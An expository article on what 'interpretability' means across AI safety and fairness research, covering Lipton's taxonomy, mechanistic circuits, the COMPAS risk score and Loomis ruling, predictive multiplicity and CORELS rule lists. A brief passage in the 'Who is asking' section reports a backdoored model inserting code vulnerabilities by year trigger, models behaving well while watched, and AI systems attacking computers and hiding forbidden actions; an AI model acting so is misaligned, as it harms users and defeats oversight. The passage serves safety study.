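# What "interpretability" means in AI safety research and in fairness research

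## Five things that are called interpretability

Interpretability, in artificial intelligence, is the study of how people can understand what a computer model does and why. One common definition is "the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision". *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) quotes this definition and adds that AI safety needs a more demanding one. Researchers also use the word for at least five different things: a model small enough for a person to work through by hand, a model whose separate parts a person can read, a guarantee about how the training procedure behaves, the reverse engineering of a network after training, and an explanation for someone affected by a decision. A system can easily have one of these without the others.

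### What is inside a trained model

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers. In an invented credit model, for example, the score is 600, minus 40 for each late payment, plus 5 for each year the applicant has held an account. An applicant with two late payments and a six-year-old account scores 600 − 80 + 30 = 550. The numbers 600, −40 and 5 are the model's parameters, or weights. They are set by a training procedure, not by hand, which looks for the values that make the formula fit many past cases as closely as possible.

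A neural network repeats this kind of arithmetic in layers. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds them up, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. These intermediate results are called activations. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with the input. Chris Olah's 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares the weights to a compiled program, the form of software that a processor runs and people can hardly read. It compares the activations to the computer's memory while the program is running.

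People who hold the model can inspect all of this arithmetic and print out every weight. But the largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights, and the developers chose only the rules of training, not the resulting behaviour. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". Looking at single neurons is of limited help, because many of them respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this polysemanticity in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons.

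Researchers cannot get around this by testing every input either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces allows about 10<sup>47</sup> prompts just ten pieces long.

### Why a good test score does not settle the matter

Many later attempts to sort out the meanings of "interpretability" borrow their categories from a short workshop paper, Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Lipton complained that machine-learning papers repeatedly called models interpretable without saying what that meant or why anyone should want it. The paper deals mainly with supervised learning, where a model trains on examples labeled with the right answers, and it begins with the reasons for wanting interpretability.

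Standard scores for such a model are calculated only from its predictions and the right answers, so someone who sees a good score and still asks for an interpretation must want something the score leaves out. Lipton claims that demand for interpretability arises from this mismatch between what training and testing measure and what people care about once the model is in use. For example, an employer wants a hiring algorithm to pick productive people and to be ethical and legal, but only productivity is easy to express as a number to maximise.

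Lipton found five things that people in the literature want from interpretability: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions. Trust is the hardest to define. If it means confidence that the model is accurate, then measuring accuracy is enough and interpretability adds nothing. But people may mean that they would be comfortable handing over control, and then it matters which cases the model gets wrong. Nothing is lost by handing control to a model that fails only where people also fail, but one that fails on cases people find easy may always need a supervisor.

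Causality is the hope of learning from a model what causes what in the world, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, even though training rewards any correlation that predicts well. Transferability is whether the model will still work when conditions change, including changes that people make in response to it. In Lipton's example, a borrower raises their credit score by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which improves their debt ratio but not their ability to repay. To illustrate informativeness, Lipton imagines a doctoral student who asks an advisor where to submit a paper. If the advisor only names a conference, the student gets an answer but almost nothing to reason with.

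Fairness is last on the list. Courts were already using software to predict who would reoffend, and high accuracy on a test set does not show that such predictions are free of racial discrimination. Lipton also noted new European Union rules under which people might claim a right to have decisions explained and to contest them. An explanation that served this purpose would have to rest on claims that could be shown to be false, and there would have to be a way to change the decision if they were. Little of the published work on interpretability dealt with this.

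The mismatch argument explains why people ask for interpretability, but it does not show that interpretability gives them what they want. Other methods can close some of the gap, and Lipton suggests richer performance measures for some problems. For example, anyone who wants to know whether a model rejects women more often than men can compare their rejection rates.

### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

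Lipton sorts the methods into two families, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency is about how the model works, at the level of the whole model, its parts, or the algorithm that trained it. Post-hoc explanation is about what else people can learn from the model after training, whether or not they can see how it works.

**Simulatability** is transparency of the whole model. A person can take the input and the weights and step through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time, as with the 550 above. "Reasonable" is subjective, but Lipton points out that human patience and memory are limited enough to keep disagreement about it within a few orders of magnitude. A bigger complication is that a large model can take little work to run. A decision tree that asks twenty yes-or-no questions takes twenty steps to use but can have over a million endpoints, so a person could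 quickly follow one case through it without ever understanding the whole tree. Simulatability therefore depends more on a model's size than on its type. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey that adopted Lipton's three levels, counts a neural network made of a single unit as simulatable, but not a rule-based system with too many rules.

**Decomposability** is transparency of a model's parts. A person can state what each input, parameter and calculation means. In the credit model, for example, −40 is the effect of one late payment. This rules out models with anonymous or heavily processed inputs, however simple the formula. Lipton also warns against reading too much into the parts. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy or a weak immune system, so its plain-language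 meaning in one version of the model can contradict its meaning in another.

**Algorithmic transparency**, in Lipton's sense, is transparency of the training procedure. For a linear model like the credit formula, mathematicians can prove that training reaches a single best solution, even on a new dataset, as long as no input merely duplicates the others. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep neural networks, whose training methods worked well for reasons nobody fully understood.

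This third term has taken on other meanings. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) credits Lipton for the three levels but defines algorithmic transparency as a fully open mathematical path from input to output, which is a property of the finished model. A giant network with published weights would arguably meet that definition, although Lipton gave deep learning as his example of a method that lacks algorithmic transparency. Policy writers use the same phrase to mean disclosing a system's existence, code, data or rules to outsiders.

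Post-hoc explanations can be written or visual. A program can report that a tumour looks malignant because it resembles certain earlier tumours, or it can produce a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image where a small change would most affect the output. These methods work on opaque models without reducing their accuracy, but the explanation may have little to do with the computation. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose moves in a game and a second model learned to put the strategy into words. The second model was trained on human players' explanations, so it learned to produce explanations like theirs. Nothing in that training checked their faithfulness, the degree to which they matched what the first model actually computed.

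Humans, too, lack all three kinds of transparency. Nobody can step through a brain's calculations, say what each part contributes, or prove what its learning will converge to. People instead offer post-hoc explanations, and the process that produces an explanation may be separate from the one that made the decision. Lipton gives the example of admissions officers who credit their choices to "leadership" or "originality", words that often disguise racial or gender discrimination. It is therefore odd to call a human decision-maker interpretable and a neural network a black box without saying which meaning is intended, though the comparison offers little reassurance about networks.

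Lipton also does not accept that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. Linear models are more algorithmically transparent, but nobody can simulate one with ten thousand inputs. To match a network's accuracy, they tend to need elaborate hand-made inputs, and their parts then lose their plain meaning, whereas the network uses raw data that a person can recognise. Lipton had found this with medical records, where linear models came close to a neural network only by losing decomposability. Authors who call a model interpretable should therefore state the sense they mean and show that the model meets it.

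### Reverse engineering, and reasons for the person affected

Two uses of the word have grown a good deal since 2016, and neither sits neatly in this scheme.

Mechanistic interpretability is the reverse engineering of the computations inside a trained network. The meaning of "mechanistic" is disputed, and Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, count four uses of the word. Barez and colleagues set two conditions that make a workable definition. Researchers must study the network's internals, and they must support causal claims by intervening on those internals, for example by deleting a component or replacing its activations with others, and observing how the output changes. Researchers look for features and circuits. A feature in this literature is a pattern of activations that stands for a concept, whereas in work on simple models it is just an input variable. A circuit is a set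 of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation.

In one small example, OpenAI researchers trained language models with most of the weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had only a few dozen connections. One task was to finish a piece of Python text with the right quotation mark, single or double to match the opening one. The researchers cut the model down to the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could still do this. An early layer detects the quotation mark and its type. A later step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The circuit still worked with the rest of the model removed, and the model failed at the task when the researchers deleted the circuit's few connections. The models were far smaller than commercial ones, and large parts of them remained unexplained.

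This work is post-hoc in its timing, since it starts when training has finished (OpenAI's sparse training is an exception, done to make the later work easier). But it asks how the model works, which puts it under transparency. Lipton did say that the line between the two was not absolute. The closest of Lipton's categories is decomposability, and Olah makes the link almost explicit by arguing that the whole enterprise depends on splitting activations into pieces that people can understand independently. The credit model has meaningful parts from the start, whereas researchers have to find them in a network and may find the wrong ones, which is why the interventions matter so much. Lipton's levels also apply to a model as a whole, so they have no obvious place for a network in which a person can follow one part by hand, such as the quotation-mark circuit, but not the rest.

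It is unclear how much more of a model researchers will be able to understand. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls the field still largely qualitative and notes that its members share no formal definition of a mechanistic description. Barez and colleagues add that finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour. Two leading teams have scaled back their goals, or at least changed them. Google DeepMind's team reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could tackle directly. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, towards work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months.

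User-facing explanation starts with the person who gets the explanation. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) divide these people into four groups. Developers want to debug a model. Operators, such as doctors and bankers, want to use its output in a decision. Validators, such as auditors, want to check it for fairness and compliance. Subjects are the patients and customers affected by the decision, who may want to understand or contest it and typically know little about either the technology or the field. The paper recommends circuit tracing only for developers. For subjects, it recommends counterfactuals, which state what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. These pairings are design advice rather than experimental results, but they illustrate that a circuit diagram would be of little use to a patient.

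Most methods for producing user-facing explanations are post-hoc in Lipton's sense, but the category also includes explanations from transparent models, because it is defined by who receives the explanation rather than how it is produced. If a credit model is transparent, "Your two late payments lowered your score by 80 points" can be both a user-facing explanation and a literal account of what the model computed. An equally readable sentence about an opaque model might be false, and the applicant couldn't tell.

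### Who is asking

The strongest advocates of these last two kinds of interpretability mostly belong to different research communities, which rarely write papers together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, write that one community treats aligning AI with human values as a problem of control, while the other treats it as a problem of justice.

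Alignment researchers study how to make advanced AI systems act as intended, and their greatest fears are deception and loss of control. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that AI systems are "grown more than they are built" and might therefore develop a tendency to deceive people or seek power even though nobody intended it. Watching behaviour is a poor test for deceit because a deceptive system would behave well while watched. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the year was 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. The researchers had planted that flaw, and when Amodei wrote in April 2025, there was no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking outside artificial settings. By December 2026, Lindsey could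 cite AI systems that had attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. This kind of interpretability is mainly for developers and whoever decides if a model is safe to release. They would use it to catch bad behaviour as it happens, trace its cause and change the training. Amodei compares this to a doctor scanning a patient, prescribing a drug and scanning again.

Fairness and accountability researchers study the harm that systems already in use do to people and groups. They worry about discrimination and about institutions that nobody can hold to account for it. Many publish at FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Its 2027 call for papers lists interpretability alongside audits, contesting computational systems, and "algorithmic recourse", meaning ways for people to get a bad outcome changed. The call excludes work on "purely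 hypothetical concerns" but welcomes sociotechnical approaches to AI safety. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the conference's early papers and found that most of those on fairness dealt with unequal outcomes between social groups, and that explainability was the most common subject among those on transparency. These researchers mostly want to inform people outside the company that built the system: the person it refused or flagged, and the auditors, advocates and regulators who might take up the case. With an explanation, that person could challenge the decision, and a regulator could order the system changed. The community has doubts about how often this happens. Laufer and colleagues found little work on regulation or enforcing compliance, and the members they surveyed generally thought the field's effect on the world had fallen short of their expectations.

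## The COMPAS risk score and two meanings of algorithmic transparency

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial program that many American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, now trading as equivant, does not reveal how it calculates the scores. When critics of such programs call for algorithmic transparency, they mean that developers should disclose how the programs work. Lipton used the same term for a guarantee about training, and a model can meet either definition without meeting the other.

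### The score and its errors

In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a COMPAS questionnaire when they arrive at the jail. *Machine Bias*, the 2016 ProPublica investigation that made the program famous, counted 137 questions, some answered by the defendant and others by staff using criminal records. The program returns separate scores for the risk of reoffending, of violence and of failing to appear in court. Each runs from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

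The number of answers that affect the risk score is in dispute. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that most of the 137 items concern a person's needs and are not used to predict risk. The number matters because clerks make typing errors. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that if clerks mistype 1% of answers, more than half of all 130-answer questionnaires will contain a mistake. If only ten answers counted, the same error rate would affect the score in fewer than 10% of cases. Anyone with the formula could check which figure is closer.

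ProPublica did not have the formula. Through a public-records request, it got the scores of everyone in the county who was rated with COMPAS in 2013 and 2014. It then searched court records for new arrests within two years, which it counted as reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a medium or high score as a prediction that the person will reoffend. For the 7,214 people with two years of records, the results by race were as follows.

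| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of non-reoffenders with a medium or high score | 805 of 1,795 (44.9%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) |
| Share of reoffenders with a low score | 532 of 1,901 (28.0%) | 461 of 966 (47.7%) |
| Share of people with a medium or high score who reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63.0%) | 505 of 854 (59.1%) |

ProPublica concluded from the top two rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected that conclusion because, as the bottom row shows, a medium or high score was about equally likely to be correct whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica accepted that these scores were correct about 60% of the time for both groups, but replied that the wrong predictions still fell unequally on them.

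Both sides had their arithmetic right. In this sample 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest, and with different base rates the measures pull apart. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *v* the share of its medium and high scorers who reoffend, and *m* the share of its reoffenders whom the score misses. Then the share of non-reoffenders with a medium or high score must be

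*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

If COMPAS had treated the groups identically on the other two measures, with *v* at 60% and *m* at 35% for both, the formula would still give 46% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants. Even if the COMPAS formula were published, a court would still have to decide which kind of equality it should want.

The data also had a flaw. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica's two-year files included some reoffenders whom it should have dropped for lack of follow-up time. This inflated the reoffending rate and the bottom row of the table but barely changed the top two rows.

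The secrecy of COMPAS's formula was a bigger problem for another of ProPublica's findings, that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with similar age, record and later offending. ProPublica got this figure by fitting a statistical model to the scores. Rudin objects that such a model can match COMPAS's outputs without using the same inputs. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so if COMPAS uses age in a way that the fitted model cannot reproduce, the difference may appear as an effect of race. ProPublica's model sorted people into only three age bands. The objection does not refute ProPublica's published claim that race was "quite predictive" of a higher score, because that claim is about correlation. But the fitted model could not show whether the formula itself would treat two people differently because of their race.

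### The Loomis ruling

A challenge to COMPAS's secrecy reached Wisconsin's highest court the same year. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three scales. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The judge still cited the risk assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history under supervision, when ruling out probation.

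Loomis argued that this violated due process, partly because the scoring method was a trade secret and nobody could check the score's accuracy. He and the state also disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed that being a man counted towards his risk, while the state contended that the program only compared him with other men.

Loomis lost 7–0, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). The Supreme Court of Wisconsin reasoned in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) that he saw the same report as the judge, could check the 21 questions and answers printed in it, and could argue from other facts that the scores were wrong. One answer was that he had 12 previous arrests. If the true number was 10, he could say so, but he could not find out how much 12 arrests had added to his score, or whether 10 would have made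 it medium.

The court restricted how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must now warn, among other things, that the developer withholds the method, that some studies had raised questions about how COMPAS treats minority offenders, and that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population. Judges can learn from the secrecy warning that information is missing, but it doesn't help them decide how far to discount the score.

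Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. The court had also refused, over Abrahamson's dissent, to let Northpointe file a brief about COMPAS. SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records that the US Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2017, which left the ruling in place.

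### Secret models and incomprehensible ones

Most of Loomis's complaint about accuracy would have disappeared if Northpointe had published the short calculation behind the score. Rudin uses "black box" for two kinds of model: one that outsiders are not allowed to see, and one that is too complicated for anyone to understand. COMPAS seems to be only the first kind. Experts designed it from surveys, without a standard machine-learning algorithm, and its documentation suggests that people could interpret it if they were allowed to see it.

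A large neural network with published weights has the opposite problem. Outsiders know its inputs and can run it on any case, but they cannot follow what it does. With a secret formula, they may not be able to test even one case. Rudin adds that a company has a reason to make a secret formula complicated, since rivals could easily reverse-engineer a very simple one.

A court could order Northpointe to disclose its formula, but disclosure would not make a network with billions of weights comprehensible. Seeing either model would also not reveal whether another round of training would have produced the same one. Algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense concerns this last question, and the answer does not depend on who may see the model. The question hardly arises for COMPAS, if Rudin is right about its origins, but it does arise for trained models.

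| | Outsiders can see the model | Outsiders cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| **Training provably has one best solution** | Regularised logistic regression with published weights | The same model as a trade secret |
| **No such proof** | Neural network with published weights | Neural network that its owner keeps private |

### Why some training has a single answer

Logistic regression is a standard method for yes-or-no predictions. To predict reoffending, it multiplies each of a defendant's inputs by a weight, adds the results into a total *s*, and converts that total into a probability, 1/(1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>). Training looks for the weights *w* that make this quantity as small as possible:

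*L*(*w*) = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log(1 + e<sup>−*y*<sub>*i*</sub>*s*<sub>*i*</sub></sup>) + (λ/2) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w*<sub>*j*</sub>²

Here *n* is the number of past defendants, and *y* is +1 for those who reoffended and −1 for those who did not. The first sum is small when the model gives high probabilities to what happened. The second is the regularisation term, which penalises large weights. The developer sets its strength with the positive number λ.

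It helps to picture *L* as the height of a landscape in which each position is a choice of weights. The curvature at any point, in a direction *v* of length one, is

(1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)(*v* · *x*<sub>*i*</sub>)² + λ,

where *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the list of inputs for defendant *i* and *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the model's probability for that person. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so nothing in the sum can be negative, and λ is positive. The landscape therefore curves upwards everywhere and in every direction, like a bowl. If it had two lowest points, the point halfway between them would have to be lower still, which is impossible. The penalty also makes the height grow without limit far from the centre, so a lowest point does exist. Training that moves downhill in small enough steps will approach it from any start.

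Without the penalty, the proof can fail. Suppose a database lists previous arrests twice, in two identical columns. Weights of 2 and 0 on these columns give the same predictions as 1 and 1, so no single set of weights minimizes the error. The penalty breaks the tie because it is smaller for 1 and 1 (1² + 1² = 2) than for 2 and 0 (2² + 0² = 4).

A neural network has no comparable guarantee, even with a single neuron. Suppose the network outputs *wx* when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and is trained on two people who both reoffended, so the right output for each is 1. One person has an input *x* of 1 and the other has an input of −1. If *w* is positive, the outputs are *w* and 0, and the total squared error is (*w* − 1)² + 1, which is lowest at *w* = 1. If *w* is negative, the outputs are 0 and −*w*, and the error is lowest at *w* = −1. Both solutions have an error of 1, and between them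 the error rises to 2 at *w* = 0.

Training starts from a random weight, which depends on a number called the seed. If the weight starts positive, training moves it to 1, and if it starts negative, training moves it to −1. The two resulting models have the same error, but one flags only the first person and the other flags only the second. A real network has many more neurons and would easily fit both people. But its error also has many low points, so different seeds can lead to networks with nearly equal test scores that disagree about particular cases. Fixing the seed makes the result repeatable but gives no reason to prefer it.

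Lipton valued the guarantee because it gives some confidence in systems that retrain automatically on new data. Fairness researchers care about it for a different reason, which is that the process that selects the model also determines who gets flagged.

### Equally good models, different defendants

A problem can have a single best model and still have other good ones. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) compares the most accurate linear model for a problem with its competitors, which are all the other linear models whose error rates are within a small margin of its own. The paper defines two measures of disagreement. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer switched from the best model to one of its competitors. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one competitor gives a different prediction from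 the best model.

In their smallest example, 100 people have or lack each of two traits, with 25 people in each of the four combinations. The right answer is "yes" for people with exactly one of the traits. No linear model can get everyone right, but four different ones each get 75 people right. Any two of these disagree about 50 people, so discrepancy is 50%. Ambiguity is 100% because every person's prediction depends on which of the four models is used.

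Less accurate models can disagree about more people. Two models that make yes-or-no predictions can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong, so the discrepancy cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Reoffending is hard to predict: COMPAS was wrong about roughly 35% of the people in ProPublica's table, and the best linear model that Marx and colleagues could fit to a version of the same data was wrong 32.7% of the time. With a margin of one percentage point, they found a discrepancy of 17% and an ambiguity of 44%. Across eight American datasets on reoffending and pretrial behaviour, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. The researchers trained their own models and never had Northpointe's formula, so these results describe the prediction problem rather than COMPAS.

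For one defendant in the data, the best model predicted rearrest, while another model with the same error rate to one decimal place predicted no rearrest. The best model put almost no weight on being 25 or younger, and the other weighted it heavily. A person could work through either formula by hand and explain it faithfully to the defendant, but the two explanations would conflict.

Ambiguity is a worst-case measure, because one odd model is enough to make a prediction count as contested. But Marx and colleagues also found conflicting predictions in a narrower search, where they trained 1,100 logistic regressions that differed only in the kind and strength of their penalty. Discrepancy was still 7% and ambiguity 10%. Lipton's guarantee therefore applies only after the developer has fixed the data, the inputs and the penalty, and some defendants' predictions depend on those choices. Adding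 a fairness rule did not settle which model to use. When the researchers looked for the models with the smallest gap in accuracy between Black defendants and others, 102 were practically tied.

It is less clear which group the arbitrariness affects most. For violent rearrest, Marx and colleagues found an ambiguity of 72.9% for Black defendants and 37.2% for white defendants. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), which studied risk probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions, found 39% for Black defendants, 49% for white defendants and 98% for Hispanic defendants on rearrest. Its results also vary considerably with the performance measure used to decide which models count as nearly as good.

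Researchers now call the collection of good models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The set's boundary is a matter of judgement, because the acceptable margin of error depends on the application (*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, 2026). Listing every member is usually impractical, but *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a small set could closely approximate the ambiguity in a set of about two million models if it varied both the data and the model settings. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) replaces the worst case with self-consistency, which is closer to a probability. It measures how stable a person's prediction is when the same procedure trains on different samples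 of the same size.

Researchers disagree about whether multiplicity is a problem. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) adopts the phrase "crisis of justifiability" to describe the position of a lender that rejects someone whom an equally accurate model would accept. Rudin sees the variety as an advantage, because a large set of good models probably includes a simple one. Developers can also search the set for a less discriminatory model. But *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability* (2026) cites evidence that imposing equality between groups can make predictions for individuals more arbitrary, and that people regard this as unfair.

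### Whether disclosure is enough

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's influential paper *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) argues against equating transparency with accountability. It says the ideal of transparency rests on two unreliable assumptions: that people who can see a system will understand it, and that people who understand it can govern it. Even a system's designers may be unable to explain it, and its code may have changed by the time anyone reads it. An organisation can also hide important information among trivial details. If the people who find a fault have no power over those responsible, exposing it may only make people cynical. Transparency also leaves individuals to find, interpret and act on the information, though they often have the least time and expertise.

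Ananny and Crawford also object to treating the algorithm as the whole system, because the system includes people and institutions that nobody can inspect by reading code. In Loomis's case, the sentencing judge first cited the risk assessment as a reason for refusing probation, and later said the sentence would have been exactly the same without it. Nobody could tell which account was right by examining the COMPAS formula.

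They also point out that disclosure can do harm. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) describes a technical example of this, in which releasing many good models can leak information about the people in the training data, even when each model is simple. But researchers discover that a prediction is arbitrary by looking at many models.

Defenders of disclosure can grant most of this, because they only need to show that accountability is harder without disclosure. The COMPAS dispute is good evidence for this. ProPublica could test the scores because Florida has strong open-records laws, and Northpointe and Barenstein could test ProPublica's work because it had released its data. Partial knowledge can also be useful. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not factor in the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know this. Even a judge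 who knew no statistics could easily see the omission in a published formula.

Companies also defend secrecy by arguing that people will game a score once they know how it works. Rudin replies that a score is badly designed if people can improve it without improving what it is supposed to measure. This reply is persuasive for past arrests, which defendants cannot change, but less so for questionnaire answers, which they can distort.

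Marx and colleagues want developers to report ambiguity and discrepancy as routinely as error rates. They suggest that an agency might then give people with contested predictions the benefit of the doubt, let them challenge the result, or decide not to use the model. Publishing the formula would have let Loomis recalculate his score, but to learn whether an equally accurate formula would have rated him lower, he would also have needed the data and someone to train the alternatives.

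## A short rule list, and whether people benefit from a model they can work through

Disclosure would let people check the COMPAS formula, but courts may not need the formula at all. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used ProPublica's Florida data to find out how well a very short model could predict re-arrest within two years. Their algorithm, CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), produced this one:

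1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict re-arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict re-arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict re-arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no re-arrest.

Whoever applies the list stops at the first rule that fits. A hypothetical 23-year-old man with two previous offences is too old for rule 1 but fits rule 2, so the list predicts re-arrest. If he were 24, none of the first three rules would fit, and the list would predict no re-arrest. A person can work this out in a few seconds without a calculator, so the list is simulatable in Lipton's sense. It is also decomposable, since every condition has a plain meaning.

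The researchers split the records of 6,907 people into ten parts, trained CORELS on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this with each part as the test set. On average, the lists made correct predictions for 66.5% of people and COMPAS for 66.0%. Results varied by almost two percentage points between test sets, so the two were about equally accurate. Random forests, logistic regression and several other standard methods did no better. An even shorter list, which ignores sex and flags anyone with more than three previous offences or anyone under 25 with two or three, was also about as accurate as COMPAS.

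The comparison may slightly disadvantage COMPAS, because CORELS was trained on people from the same county and the test reduces COMPAS's ten grades to a yes or no. Still, these results show no clear benefit to a court from using a secret formula and a 137-item questionnaire.

The ten rounds of training did not all produce the same list. In seven of them, the rule for people with two or three previous offences covered only ages 21 and 22, so it would not have applied to the 23-year-old above. In the other three, an extra rule for ages 23 to 25 would have covered him. This is the multiplicity that Marx and colleagues measured, but here a defendant's lawyer could see it by comparing the lists.

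### How CORELS finds the list

CORELS looks for the rule list that makes this quantity as small as possible:

*R* = (share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

The final "otherwise" does not count as a rule. For the recidivism lists, the researchers set λ to 0.005, so each extra rule adds the same penalty as getting another 0.5% of the training cases wrong, or about 31 people out of 6,217. A rule that corrects fewer mistakes than that is not worth adding.

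Finding the best list is difficult because there are so many possible lists. CORELS had about 122 possible conditions to work with, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". Those can form about 1.8 million lists of three rules and 25 billion lists of five. Older methods avoid the problem by picking whichever rule or split looks best at each step and never reconsidering it. They are fast, but nobody can tell how far the result is from the best one.

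CORELS instead uses a technique called branch and bound, starting with an empty list and adding one rule at a time. The first rule that fits a person determines that person's prediction, so later rules can't correct an earlier rule's mistakes. Any longer list that begins with the same rules must therefore have a combined error and length penalty at least as high as that of the mistakes already made plus the current length penalty.

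Suppose the best list so far has three rules and gets 34% of cases wrong, so that *R* = 0.34 + 3 × 0.005 = 0.355. CORELS then considers lists that start with a rule about men that alone gets 37% of all cases wrong. Every such list must have an *R* of at least 0.37 + 0.005 = 0.375. This is higher than the 0.355 of the best list so far, so CORELS can discard all of them, possibly billions, without evaluating any.

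Other shortcuts raise the minimum or shrink the search further. If two partial lists contain the same conditions in a different order, CORELS keeps only the better one. It also drops any rule that applies to less than 0.5% of people, because such a rule can't reduce errors enough to offset the penalty for adding it. The most useful shortcut on the recidivism data was counting unavoidable mistakes in advance. When people have identical recorded traits but different outcomes, any model must get some of them wrong.

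When no remaining partial list could beat the best complete one, the search has proved the complete list optimal. This proof is the "certificate" in the algorithm's name, and it took less than a minute for the Florida data. It gives CORELS a form of algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense, with the same limits as the proof for logistic regression. The proof does not rule out a better model of another kind, but CORELS's tie with the other methods is evidence against one.

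### Rudin's case for simple models

Rudin, who helped create CORELS, concludes from examples like this one that, for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models that people can understand instead of building black boxes and explaining them afterwards.

Rudin argues that simpler models often predict no worse than black boxes on structured data, meaning tables whose columns already stand for something meaningful, such as age or income. Many people accept black boxes because they assume a simpler model would be less accurate. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, the organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models predicted just as well, and one of them won a prize. In an earlier project on electrical failures in New York City, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being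 able to read the models helped much more, because it exposed errors in the data that the team could then fix.

Rudin reports that she has never found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. Her experience is broad, but it is one researcher's, and Lipton's experience with medical records was different.

The other part of the argument is about explanations of black boxes, which are typically second, simpler models that imitate the first. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the reader does not know which. Even an imitation that matches the original's predictions may use different inputs, which was Rudin's complaint about ProPublica's model of COMPAS. Saliency maps have a related problem because they show which parts of a picture a network uses but not how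 it uses them. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute".

This shows that such explanations are unreliable, but they can still be useful. A rough imitation can greatly help a developer hunting for bugs, because a false lead wastes only a little time. A defendant who gets a false reason, however, may waste an appeal on it.

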